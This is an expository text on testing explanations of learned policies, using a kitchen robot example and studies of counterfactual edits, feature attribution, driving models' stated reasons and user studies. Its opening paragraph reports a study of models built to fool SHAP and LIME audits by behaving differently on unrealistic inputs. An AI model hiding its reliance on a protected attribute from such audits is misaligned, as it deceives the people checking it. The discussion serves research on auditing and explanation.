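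A developer could also exploit this freedom deliberately. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines models that rely on a protected attribute for realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones. These models misled SHAP and LIME, two popular explanation methods that test a model on altered inputs, as well as two measures for evaluating such explanations.

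### Testing the policy on the vase

The owner can put the vase on the table and run the policy. If the arm goes straight over the vase in 20 of 20 runs, the policy doesn't avoid this vase under these conditions. This holds however unfamiliar the vase is, because she is testing the policy directly. She should still repeat the test with the vase in other positions and under different lighting, since a policy's response to an unfamiliar object may depend on small details.

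We can't infer what she wants from the result, because she never showed the robot how to treat the vase. She may care more about the vase than about all her tumblers.

The mug, the transparent plate and the pepper mill from the previous section can separate confounded features only because they are unlike the training objects. If the robot goes around the mug, it may be responding to the mug's shape, or it may go around anything it hasn't seen before.

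To test whether the robot avoids a mug because of its shape or because it is unfamiliar, the tester can add unfamiliar objects that are low, opaque and solid, such as a sponge, a paperback and a folded cloth. Suppose the robot's closest distance averages 4 cm for a familiar chopping board, 9 cm for the mug and 4 cm for each new object. Unfamiliarity alone then doesn't seem to cause the detour. If the average were also 9 cm for the new objects, the tester couldn't attribute the detour to the mug's shape.

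She could instead use only objects close to the training data, such as tumblers between 10 and 14 cm tall. But if the policy avoids everything taller than 6 cm, the robot will take the same detour around all of them, and height will appear not to matter. Hooker and Mentch point out that methods based on small changes can miss a threshold in this way. As a compromise, she could use transparent tumblers 10, 8, 6 and 4 cm tall. Each is only slightly less familiar than the one before, and she can see where the robot's behaviour changes.

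### Should an explanation use inputs that could not occur?

Researchers who explain predictions from tables of data have argued about a similar problem. Permutation importance, a common method, shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Hooker and Mentch object that this creates combinations of values with few or no similar examples in the data. If a medical dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men.

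In one simulation, Hooker and Mentch gave five features equal influence on the outcome. When two of these had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked that pair above the other three for both random forests and neural networks. It also often ranked the pair above a feature with 20% more influence. This didn't happen with linear regression, which extrapolated correctly because the true relationship was linear. Hooker and Mentch recommend either retraining the model without the feature being assessed or drawing replacement values that fit the example's other features.

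Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat an algorithm's inputs as the causes of its output, so we may set each input separately even if the corresponding properties always occur together in the world. Their example uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. A feature's share is the average change in the expected output when we learn its value, across every possible order of learning the features' values.

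Suppose half the objects on the table are tall and transparent, the other half are neither, and the policy makes a detour exactly when an object is transparent. For a tall, transparent tumbler, the output is 1 (a detour) and the average output is ½, so the difference to divide between height and transparency is ½.

| Method | If we learn only that the object is tall | Share for height | Share for transparency |
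|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the correlation | Expected output rises from ½ to 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Set inputs independently | Expected output stays at ½ | 0 | ½ |

If we keep the correlation between height and transparency, height gets half the credit even though the policy ignores it, because every tall object in the data is also transparent. Setting the two inputs independently gives the right answer for this policy, but it requires the policy's output for tall opaque objects. These don't occur in the data, so a trained network's output for them is an extrapolation.

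The two sides are closer than they seem. In another of Hooker and Mentch's simulations, one feature had no influence on the outcome, but the random forest still responded to it in regions without data. Shuffling that feature therefore correctly showed that the forest responded to it, but wrongly suggested that it influenced the outcome.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right method depends on the question. For a model that predicts whether people will repay loans, they ranked each applicant's features by importance and set the top ones to their average values. This reduced the predicted risk much more when the ranking came from setting inputs independently, so that method would be more useful to an applicant who wants approval. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, keeping the correlations identified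 more of those genes. By this reasoning, a tester who wants to know what a robot's policy responds to should vary the features independently. If she wants to know what the user cares about, dividing the credit equally between height and transparency reflects the lack of evidence, but it doesn't tell her which one the user cares about.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour far from its training data as "extrapolation, not interpretation", and recommends using another model to generate only realistic inputs. That second model then needs checking too. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) similarly notes that when a method estimates which values occur together, errors in the estimate carry over into the explanation.

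Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest clarity rating to a method that draws every missing feature independently, which produces even more impossible combinations than shuffling does. A clear explanation can therefore depend on inputs that never occur.

Testing a household robot's policy on objects or scenes outside its training data is more useful when the robot could encounter them. The owner can buy a tall opaque vase tomorrow, so she has good reason to find out what the policy does with one, even though it has to extrapolate. Its response to a tumbler floating above the table is much less useful to her.

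Janzing and colleagues' argument is also harder to apply to a policy that takes camera images, because the inputs are pixels and nobody can set "height" without deciding what the whole picture should look like.

### Edited pictures

A glass tumbler pasted into an image may have a hard outline or the wrong shadow, or the tablecloth behind it may not look distorted. People can rate how realistic the image looks, but a network may respond to details that people don't notice.

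A researcher can check for this with placebo edits, which use the same editing process but shouldn't change the robot's behaviour. One is to paste in a patch of tablecloth, as suggested earlier, and another is to cut out a tumbler and paste it back in the same place. Suppose mean validity is 0.62 in the original photographs, 0.57 with the patch and 0.48 with a pasted tumbler. Validity drops by 0.14 with the tumbler but also by 0.05 with the patch, so the tumbler itself may account for only about 0.09. The patch doesn't test for the effect of the tumbler's missing shadow, which could matter even if the patch had no effect.

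Image generators can make more realistic edits. Majumdar and colleagues use one to predict how often a policy will succeed under new conditions, without running the robot in them:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary runs and describe a change in words, such as adding a black trash can.
2. Generate four edited versions of each image, and let a vision-language model choose the best one or reject them all.
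3. Pass the chosen images through the policy, and record the list of numbers $\phi$ that it computes from each before choosing a movement.
4. Measure how far each list is from those of the most similar training images.
5. Flag the images whose distance exceeds a threshold, and use the share that remains unflagged as the predicted success rate.

The distance between images $o$ and $o'$ is

$$1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o')}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o')\|},$$

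which is 0 if the two lists are proportional and 1 if they are perpendicular. The researchers set the threshold using the policy's ordinary success rate. If it normally succeeds in 65% of runs, they choose a threshold that flags about 35% of ordinary images. If 90 of 100 edited images then exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

The researchers compared the predictions with more than 500 runs on a real robot, covering twelve changes to the lighting, background, nearby objects and table height. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Part of this error comes from the measurements, since a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points after 20 runs. Using real photographs of the changed scenes didn't help, and the errors were 20 and 21 points. However, the researchers had only about 20 photographs for each change, compared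 with 100 edited images.

This method predicts failures but can't tell whether the robot will avoid an object. A large distance means the scene is unusual for the policy, but the robot might respond by going too far around the vase or by hitting it. The edits also have faults. Changing the lighting doesn't move the shadows, and a new object can have different shapes in the overhead and wrist cameras' images because the program edits them separately. The method also can't detect changes that the cameras don't show, such as a heavier object.

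Generating a video of the whole altered run is even less reliable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, tested nine models that generate video from a starting image, using simulated chain reactions of colliding objects. They deleted, moved or resized an object, or changed its mass, and simulated what should happen. The generated videos often failed to both change the motions that depended on the object and preserve the others. These scenes didn't include robot arms, but the result is a reason not to use a generated video as evidence of what would have happened without the glass.

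### What the encoder leaves out

If the tabletop encoder gives two photographs $I$ and $I'$ the same 15-number code, the classifier can't distinguish them, whatever path $z_\theta$ the researcher tries:

$$E(I) = E(I') \quad\Rightarrow\quad C(E(I), z_\theta) = C(E(I'), z_\theta).$$

If a cracked tumbler and an intact one get the same code, a researcher who swaps them will find no effect on validity, even if the user wants the robot to stay well away from the cracked one. If she were instead testing the robot's policy, and the policy's own network did not represent the crack, "no effect" would be correct for the policy.

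Training does little to make the encoder keep some details. A fork that covers 50 of a photograph's 10,000 pixels contributes little to the reconstruction error. If height and transparency always occur together, either one is enough to predict the validity labels, so the encoder may drop one of them, even if a researcher later wants to separate the two.

She can look for such losses by using the decoder to rebuild the edited photograph. If the vase disappears or turns into a tumbler, she shouldn't trust the classifier's output about vases. If the vase appears, the encoder has kept it, but the classifier's output may still be arbitrary.

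A researcher could change an object's height or transparency directly if the code had a separate number for each. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee such a code from unlabelled data without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

A simple case shows why. Suppose height $z_1$ and transparency $z_2$ vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

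$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and a decoder can produce the same photographs from them, so the photographs alone aren't enough to determine whether an encoder has learned $z_1$ and $z_2$ or $u_1$ and $u_2$. If it has learned $u_1$ and $u_2$, raising $u_1$ by 1 while holding $u_2$ fixed raises both height and transparency by about 0.71. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains the general proof in similar terms. For any code that separates the factors, there is another model of the same data in which changing one factor changes every number in that code.

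The same group's follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), says that this doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. But researchers have to state what structure they are assuming. In its experiments, the group also couldn't reliably tell without labels which models had separated the factors well.

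The tabletop encoder's validity labels don't help with confounded features. But Angelov and colleagues edit the photograph rather than the code, so their test requires the code to retain the edited object but doesn't need each number in the code to have a separate meaning.

### Checking whether an answer has support

Before relying on a surrogate's prediction about a new object, a researcher can train several surrogates and check whether their predictions agree. She can also measure how far the new scene is from the training scenes. In an example with invented numbers, she trains five surrogates and finds that 95% of ordinary held-out scenes are at a distance below 0.06 from the training scenes.

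| Object added | Change in mean validity across the five surrogates | Distance from training scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler with a new shape | −0.15 to −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Vase | −0.33 to 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Cracked tumbler | −0.14 to −0.13 | 0.01 |

The answer for the new tumbler has reasonable support. For the vase, she should report that the demonstrations don't determine the answer. She should not average the five results, because the average may be a moderate effect that none of the surrogates predicted.

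The cracked tumbler passes both checks only because the surrogates don't detect the crack. A distance computed from a network's code can't reflect a difference that the code doesn't preserve. Agreement between networks can also mislead because networks with the same design and training data may make the same errors when they extrapolate. Using several designs makes this less likely.

Where possible, the researcher should put a real vase on the table instead of editing one into the image. A real vase has the right shadows and looks consistent from every camera, and the robot can complete its path around it. But the vase is still outside the policy's training data, and a surrogate's output for a photograph of a real vase can be just as arbitrary as its output for an edited one. To find out what the user wants, the researcher has to ask her or let her demonstrate a path with the vase on the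 table.

### Asking the user which changes should matter

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, combine a demonstration with a question. In their example, a robot has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when its user asks for her glass mug. The procedure has five steps:

1. The user watches the failed run and gives one demonstration of what she wanted.
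2. A program edits properties of the objects in the scene, such as colour or material, and runs the policy on each edited scene.
3. It chooses the smallest set of edits that makes the policy's actions match her demonstration.
4. It shows her the failed run and the successful one, and asks whether the edited property should matter for the task.
5. If she says no, it copies her demonstration into scenes with other values of that property and uses the copies to retrain the policy.

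The third step minimises the number of edited properties, provided that

$$|a_t^{cf} - a_t^h| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every time } t,$$

where $a_t^{cf}$ is the policy's action in the edited scene, $a_t^h$ is the user's action and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the researchers allow.

Suppose the robot in the kitchen hits the opaque vase and the owner demonstrates a detour. The program finds that the policy would have made the same detour if the vase had been transparent. It asks her whether transparency should matter, and she says no. The program then copies her detour into scenes with vases of different transparency. The program could identify transparency as the cause by testing the policy, but only the owner could decide whether it should affect the robot's path.

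Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings with 20 people, who gave 240 responses. People identified the property that had caused a failure significantly more often when they saw the edited, successful run. The improvement was largest in a task with a robot arm, where objects could have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours. In a pilot study of that task, none of the five participants did better than chance without the edited run.

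The size of the benefit is less certain. Peng and colleagues call this a comparison between different groups, but they also describe asking the questions before and after showing the edited run. If the same people answered twice, seeing the task again may have helped. A program also generated the desired demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with a person's less precise movements.

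When the edited property mattered for the task, people recognised this 79% of the time. The researchers had told them what the task required, for example going to the blue object, so this figure doesn't measure how well people report their own preferences. In about one case in five, a person would have approved an edit that she should have rejected, and the program would then have trained the policy to ignore a property that mattered.

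The method needs a list of properties and an editor that can change them realistically. If the list omits transparency, the program may find no explanation for the crash, or may attribute it to another property that happens to change the robot's path. The search also grows quickly. With two objects, 29 shapes and 81 colours, there are 216 ways to change one property and more than 16,000 ways to change two. Peng and colleagues suggest checking whether an object's presence matters before trying its individual properties.

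## Testing an explanation against the robot and its users

A tester can check an explanation, such as "the robot goes around open vessels", by using it to predict what the robot will do in new scenes. The scenes that led her to the explanation can't test it, because she chose it to fit them. For example, she may have settled on "open vessels" after the robot went around a mug but not a transparent plate or a pepper mill. Those runs fit "anything with a raised round rim" just as well.

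The new scenes also have to distinguish the explanation from its rivals. For example, putting glasses in the middle of the table and plates at the edge made it possible to tell whether the robot avoids glasses or avoids the edge.

### A scorecard for the kitchen robot

A tester can proceed as follows:

1. Choose new objects, including some that should have no effect and some for which a rival explanation makes a different prediction.
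2. Write down the prediction for each object, and what will count as a detour, before the robot moves.
3. Run the robot several times with each object, in shuffled order.
4. Count hits and misses, separately for predicted detours and predicted straight paths.
5. Compare the total with the score of a simpler rule, such as "the robot never makes a detour".

Writing the predictions down first matters because some paths are ambiguous. A tester who hopes for a detour may count a slight bend near a baking tin as one. The objects that should have no effect serve the same purpose as placebo edits to a photograph. If she tested only vessels, "the robot goes around everything" would score as well as her own explanation.

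Suppose she tests "open vessels" on seven new objects, with ten runs each. The results are invented.

| New object | Prediction | Detours in 10 runs | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saucepan | Detour | 10 | 10 |
| Soup bowl | Detour | 9 | 9 |
| Square baking tin | Detour | 2 | 2 |
| Napkin ring | No detour | 8 | 2 |
| Sponge | No detour | 0 | 10 |
| Paperback | No detour | 1 | 9 |
| Rolling pin | No detour | 0 | 10 |

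The explanation correctly predicts whether the robot makes a detour in 52 of 70 runs, or 74%. It is right in 21 of the 30 runs where it predicts a detour and 31 of the 40 where it doesn't. Always predicting no detour would be right in 40 of the 70, or 57%, so the explanation does better, but not by a wide margin.

The 70 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because ten runs with one saucepan test the explanation on only one new object. The explanation is right about five of the seven objects, and tossing a coin for each object would do at least that well 23% of the time.

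The wrong predictions are more useful than the total score. The robot doesn't avoid a vessel with a square rim, but it does avoid a ring that isn't a vessel. The rule "the robot avoids anything with a raised round rim" would have scored 64 out of 70, or 91%. But the tester came up with this rule after seeing the results, so these runs can't test it. She needs new written predictions for more objects, such as a roll of tape and a square vase.

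### Cardboard boxes in front of a real robot

In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) tested computer-generated predictions on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner (LiDAR) that measures the distance to the nearest object in every direction. The robot's policy, trained by trial and error in simulation, takes in 180 distance readings and the position of a goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed.

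The user names an action, and a program looks for obstacles that would make the policy choose it. The program describes each imaginary obstacle as a circle or rectangle, works out what the laser would measure, and combines this with the real readings:

$$d_i = \min(b_i, c_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the real distance in direction $i$ and $c_i$ is the distance to the imaginary obstacle. If a wall is 2 m away and the imaginary box is 0.5 m away in the same direction, the new reading is 0.5 m. If the box is 3 m away, behind the wall, the reading stays at 2 m. The formula therefore represents adding objects to the room without taking anything away, which a person can do with cardboard boxes. To choose the obstacles, the program uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates, recombines them and makes random changes.

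Remman and Lekkas also tried DiCE, a general-purpose method for finding counterfactuals. It produced scattered laser readings that looked like noise, because it didn't account for neighbouring beams usually hitting the same object. Nobody could test that explanation on the robot, because no arrangement of boxes would produce such readings.

In the first physical test, the robot was in an open space with its goal straight ahead. The researchers asked what would make it reverse without turning much, and the program generated ten answers, each with an obstacle directly in front of the robot. The researchers placed a cardboard box to match one of these answers, and the robot began by reversing, as predicted. Its turning commands were noisy, which the researchers attribute to differences between the simulation and the real room.

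For the second test, they put a large box in front of the robot, which made the policy reverse to the left. They then tried to make the robot crash by using the program to find a change that would make it drive forward. The result was to add more obstacles in front, which makes little sense to a person. They placed a small box slightly to the right of the large one. The robot moved forward at first, but it didn't crash. It edged forward and backward, turned right and drove around both boxes.

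The prediction of the first movement was correct in both tests. The second test is better evidence for the method, because hardly anyone would have guessed that a second box would make the robot advance, while it was easy to guess that a box in front would make it back away. Two successes are still few, since a method that was right half the time would get both right a quarter of the time. Another useful test would have been to place a box behind the robot, where it should have no effect. Remman and Lekkas note that reversing just because there are obstacles behind it would be a sign of irrational behaviour.

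The researchers did not get the crash they hoped for because the program predicts only the robot's next action. Remman and Lekkas describe this as a limitation of counterfactual explanations for any sequence of decisions. A kitchen robot might first move left because of a glass and still pass it on the right. An explanation of the detour therefore has to predict the whole path, and the tester should score all of it.

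The researchers examined a third case only in simulation. The policy tended to turn left, so they placed a virtual box 2.5 m ahead and asked what would make it turn right. All 100 answers included an obstacle on the left. They concluded that the policy turns left by default and turns right only when something blocks the way. A physical test would be easy because it needs only one more box on the left and, as a control, one on the right.

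Predictions can also fail when chance events differ from those in the original run. *ACTER* (2024) describes a program that looks for changes to an agent's actions that would have prevented a failure. All the changes it kept prevented the failure under the original conditions. In simulated highway driving, they still prevented it in 85% of cases on average when the other vehicles behaved differently. In a simulation of growing a tomato plant, they prevented it in 0% of cases when the weather varied. An explanation such as "the plant would have lived with more water on the first day" could therefore be true of one run without helping to prevent a failure in the next.

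### Reasons that a model puts into words

Some vision-language-action models generate a written reason before they output a movement. This reason is also an output of the network, and it needs the same tests as a researcher's explanation.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. For each scene, they kept the camera images fixed, replaced the model's text with an edited version, and had the model generate a path from it. They then measured the average distance between corresponding points on the new and original paths.

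Their edits included these:

- deleting the text, or replacing it with dots of the same length
- reversing the decision, for example from "nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a truck on the left
- stating that the path ahead was clear and there was no need to stop
- inserting the decision from a different scene

Any change to the text can shift the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had another language model paraphrase each reason, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

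$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}},$$

where $d_T$ is how far the path moves after edit $T$. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 m.

They expressed these distances as percentages of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. Changing the meaning had the largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5, where reversing the decision moved the path by 19.46%. For AutoVLA and ORION, edits that changed the meaning averaged only 3.26%, while deleting the text or replacing it with dots averaged 15.65%. These two models depend more on having some text than on what it means. ORION's path moved no more after a reversal than after a paraphrase.

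A small percentage doesn't by itself prove that the model doesn't use its stated reason. Driving blind can change a path by several metres, while moving from one side of a lane to the other changes it by perhaps one, so a model that followed the edited text exactly could get a low score. The measure also doesn't account for direction, so a path that moved the wrong way would count as much as one that moved the right way.

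A careful driver might also be right to disregard a false reason. If the text reads "the road is clear" but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should stop. But if the cameras determine the path regardless of the text, the text doesn't cause the car to stop.

### Whether the car turns as stated

Manalu and colleagues also took unedited scenes in which the text specified that the car would go left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. On the driving dataset DriveLM, AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes. The table shows the results for three models on another dataset, PhysicalAI-AV, with each path change given as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

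| Model | Path change, decision reversed | Path change, text deleted | Turned in the stated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Less than 1% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text is a good guide to which way the car will turn, but reversing the decision stated in the text has a fairly small effect on the car's path. This can happen if the images influence both the text and the path. A passenger could use the text to predict the turn, as she could use a barometer to predict rain, but changing the text wouldn't reliably change the turn.

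Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to the meaning of an edited reason, but the text it generated itself predicted the direction no better than chance. The median final sideways positions of paths whose text contained "left" and those whose text contained "right" differed by only 0.01 m, compared with 7.06 m for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

Curved roads may partly explain the result for the Alpamayo models. Their text can describe small movements such as "nudge right", and a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still end up to the left of its starting direction. Measuring each path relative to the centre of the lane would avoid this problem. Even so, a passenger who used the text to predict where the car would end up would be wrong about half the time.

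Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text changed its path barely more than paraphrasing the text did. So the model seems to take much the same path whether it has its usual reason or none, although a false reason can mislead it.

### Removing the object that the model named

The researchers then tested whether the stated reasons depended on what was in the scene. If the text cited a stopped truck, they removed the truck from the camera images and ran the model again to get a new reason and a new path. They did this with every model except ORION.

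A detector found the named object in the first frame where it was visible, and other programs traced its outline through the remaining frames and camera views. People corrected the outlines by hand. To choose a tool for erasing the object, the researchers had five people rate clips from three candidates on a scale from 1 to 5. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, and the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. ObjectClear can also remove shadows, reflections and glare, which might otherwise reveal the erased object. The researchers discarded scenes where traces were still visible, such as the red glow of an erased vehicle's tail lights.

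After the removal, the models' texts no longer mentioned the missing object. This suggests that the models had drawn the objects they cited from the images rather than from stock phrases. However, the paths didn't always change to match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right because of a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues judged this by inspecting the outputs and give no count, so we don't know how often such mismatches occur.

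The edits left the record of the car's recent motion unchanged. If the car had started braking for a pedestrian, that record would still show the braking after she was removed from the images, and the path might continue the slowdown for that reason. Removing an object of similar size that the text hadn't mentioned would also show how much of any response comes from the editing itself.

These results all concern driving, and the percentages probably don't apply to robot arms. A car's speed and lane limit where it can go in the next few seconds, whereas an arm can often pass a glass on either side. The text might therefore have more influence on an arm, but this would have to be tested. The experiments on manipulation models described earlier changed the user's instruction or removed an object from the scene, rather than editing a reason the model had generated.

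The same tests would work in a kitchen. Suppose the robot's display reads "Going left to keep away from the glass." Paraphrasing this sentence moves the path by 1 cm on average, changing "left" to "right" moves it by 2 cm, and blanking the camera moves it by 11 cm. The change in meaning therefore has $(2 - 1)/11$, or 9%, of the effect of blanking the camera. If the path straightens when the tester removes the glass, the glass causes the detour and the sentence contributes little to it.

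The explanation may still be useful if it names the right object in other scenes. The tester can put out the saucepan, the napkin ring and the baking tin and check whether the explanation names all and only the objects whose removal changes the robot's path. If the robot goes around the napkin ring but the explanation names the edge of the table, the robot's owner shouldn't rely on the explanation to find out what the robot avoids.

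### Do explanations help people predict?

An explanation can pass every test against the robot and still not help the robot's owner, for example because she misunderstands it. A researcher can check whether it helps by comparing how well the owner predicts the robot's behaviour when she has the explanation and when she doesn't.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out such a test for language models. If $x$ is the original question, $y$ is the model's answer, $e$ is an explanation of that answer and $x_{cf}$ is an altered question, a predictor $P$ guesses the model's answer to the altered question twice:

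$$\hat y^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{cf}), \qquad \hat y^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{cf}).$$

The explanation is useful to the extent that the second guess is right more often than the first. For the kitchen robot, $x$ would be a table with a glass, $y$ the robot's detour and $x_{cf}$ the same table with a mug. People may guess better the second time just because they have thought about the scene again, so with human participants it is safer to give the explanation to only one of two groups.

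The instructions matter too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers explicitly told participants to predict the robot's answer rather than give the answer they believed was correct. Likewise, an owner should predict where her robot will go, even if she thinks it should go somewhere else.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2021), Frost, Watkins and colleagues tested how well people could predict the behavior of a simulated agent in a grid of four rooms. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room but usually failed from another. Each participant watched ten videos of it. One group saw ordinary runs chosen at random, and another saw runs that included the moments when the policy most strongly favored one action. The third group saw the agent continue by itself after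 a separate program had steered it to places all over the grid, which the researchers call counterfactual states.

Participants then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Those who had seen the counterfactual videos were right 36.38% of the time, compared with 14.58% for those who had seen the videos of confident moments and 4% for those who had seen the random ones.

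The improvement over the other groups was statistically significant, but mostly because people who saw the counterfactual videos weren't misled. People who had seen only the familiar room had probably watched the agent succeed repeatedly, and one of the wrong answers showed it succeeding. With ten people per group and ten questions each, the 36.38% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it can't be distinguished from guessing. This is a poor result because the counterfactual videos included the agent's behaviour in the room the questions were about.

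In a second task, people predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given place. The counterfactual group was right 69% of the time and the other two groups 63% and 64%, but the differences were not significant. Frost and colleagues suggest that online participants had little experience with such agents and assumed, for example, that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. People may need a statement of the rule as well as examples. Alabdulkarim and colleagues had more success with written explanations, though only in a small grid.

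### Finding the cause of a failure

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect on a different task. A simulated agent tried to make coffee from odd ingredients and failed because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed something. Seventy people saw a video and four snapshots of each failed run and picked the cause from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. One group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing how the scene would have had to look for the agent to act correctly.

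People with the extra pictures found the cause 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for those without them. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The pictures helped in all four scenarios, most clearly when the researchers had moved an essential object (86% against 33%). When the researchers had removed an object the recipe didn't need, only 27% of people found the cause with the pictures, and 3% without them.

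The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that it would fail when anything changed. The generated picture could therefore resemble that layout, and participants could look for the difference between it and the snapshot. A robot trained in many kitchens has no single expected scene, so its pictures might be harder to interpret. The study tested whether people could diagnose a failure they had just watched, but not whether they could predict what the agent would do in another kitchen.

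Singh and colleagues measured satisfaction, trust and mental workload separately, and all three improved with the pictures. The increase in trust may not be desirable, because the agent failed or worked inefficiently in every scenario participants saw, and someone who understands why a robot knocks over glasses may have good reason to trust it less.

### Preferring an explanation

It is easier to ask people which explanation they like. In a 2023 study, Nashed and colleagues showed 189 people clips of a simulated car changing speed or lane and asked them to rank seven automatically generated explanations. Participants preferred explanations from the causal method to those from older methods that used the same kind of information.

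Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, describe in more detail a ranking study with about 200 people, the same seven methods and the same order of preference. It may well be the same study, so the two publications shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Participants ranked the explanations by how well they felt each would help someone understand the car. One older method's explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal method's explanation added that a collision in the left lane was 2 seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

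The kind of information in an explanation seems to have mattered to people at least as much as whether the method was causal. They ranked an older method that mentioned features of the current scene above the causal explanations that mentioned rewards or the probabilities of different outcomes. People might therefore prefer to hear that a robot took a detour because of a glass on the table than because of a penalty, even if the explanation about the penalty predicts the robot's behaviour better.

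In another study, Nashed and colleagues asked about 200 people to rate how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. Some participants imagined being passengers and others imagined being drivers who could take over, and the two groups responded differently to explanations about possible future states. Ratings of trust and understanding were correlated at 0.68, which could mean that understanding builds trust, or that people who like an explanation rate it highly on every question. The researchers acknowledge that self-reported trust has weaknesses, and they leave tests of what people understand about the planner to future work.

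Suppose the kitchen robot's owner can choose between two explanations. "It is looking after your glasses" gets an average rating of 4.6 out of 5, and people who read it correctly predict the robot's path for 6 of 12 new objects. "It goes around anything with a raised round rim" gets 3.2, and people who read it are right about 10 of 12. People like the first explanation more, but someone who believes it may leave a square glass vase in the robot's way. The user study design in *RACCER* (2023) has separate parts for how well people understand an agent's behaviour and how satisfied they are with the explanations.

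### A network in place of the person

Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for human participants, which avoided the expense of a user study. They wanted to explain a learned reward function, which is a network's estimate of what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. Each explanation consists of two short paths from the same starting point, one that the agent took and one that it could have taken, with the average reward for each. In their simulated burning building, one path might lead towards a person who needs rescuing and the other away from her.

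The stand-in network learned from 800 such pairs and then predicted the rewards for paths it hadn't seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in reward. The network learned more from pairs produced by a search for good explanations than from pairs chosen at random.

This shows that the pairs contain some information about the reward function, but a person might not be able to extract it. The network received 46 measurements of each path and could use all of them at once, and it was trained on 800 examples, more than an owner is likely to look through. Shorter explanations helped the network little, whereas Wehner and colleagues expect that people can consider only a few features at a time. They say that their experiments don't show whether the explanations would inform a human user.

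Testing an explanation of a kitchen robot on people needn't be expensive. A researcher could give the explanation to half of a group of 40 and show everyone photographs of the same 12 tables with new objects on them. Each person marks where they expect the robot to go, and the researcher then runs the robot. If the researcher uses the explanation to predict 11 of the 12 tables correctly, but the people who read it get only 7 right, the wording needs work. If they follow the explanation correctly and still get only 7 right, the explanation is wrong about the robot.
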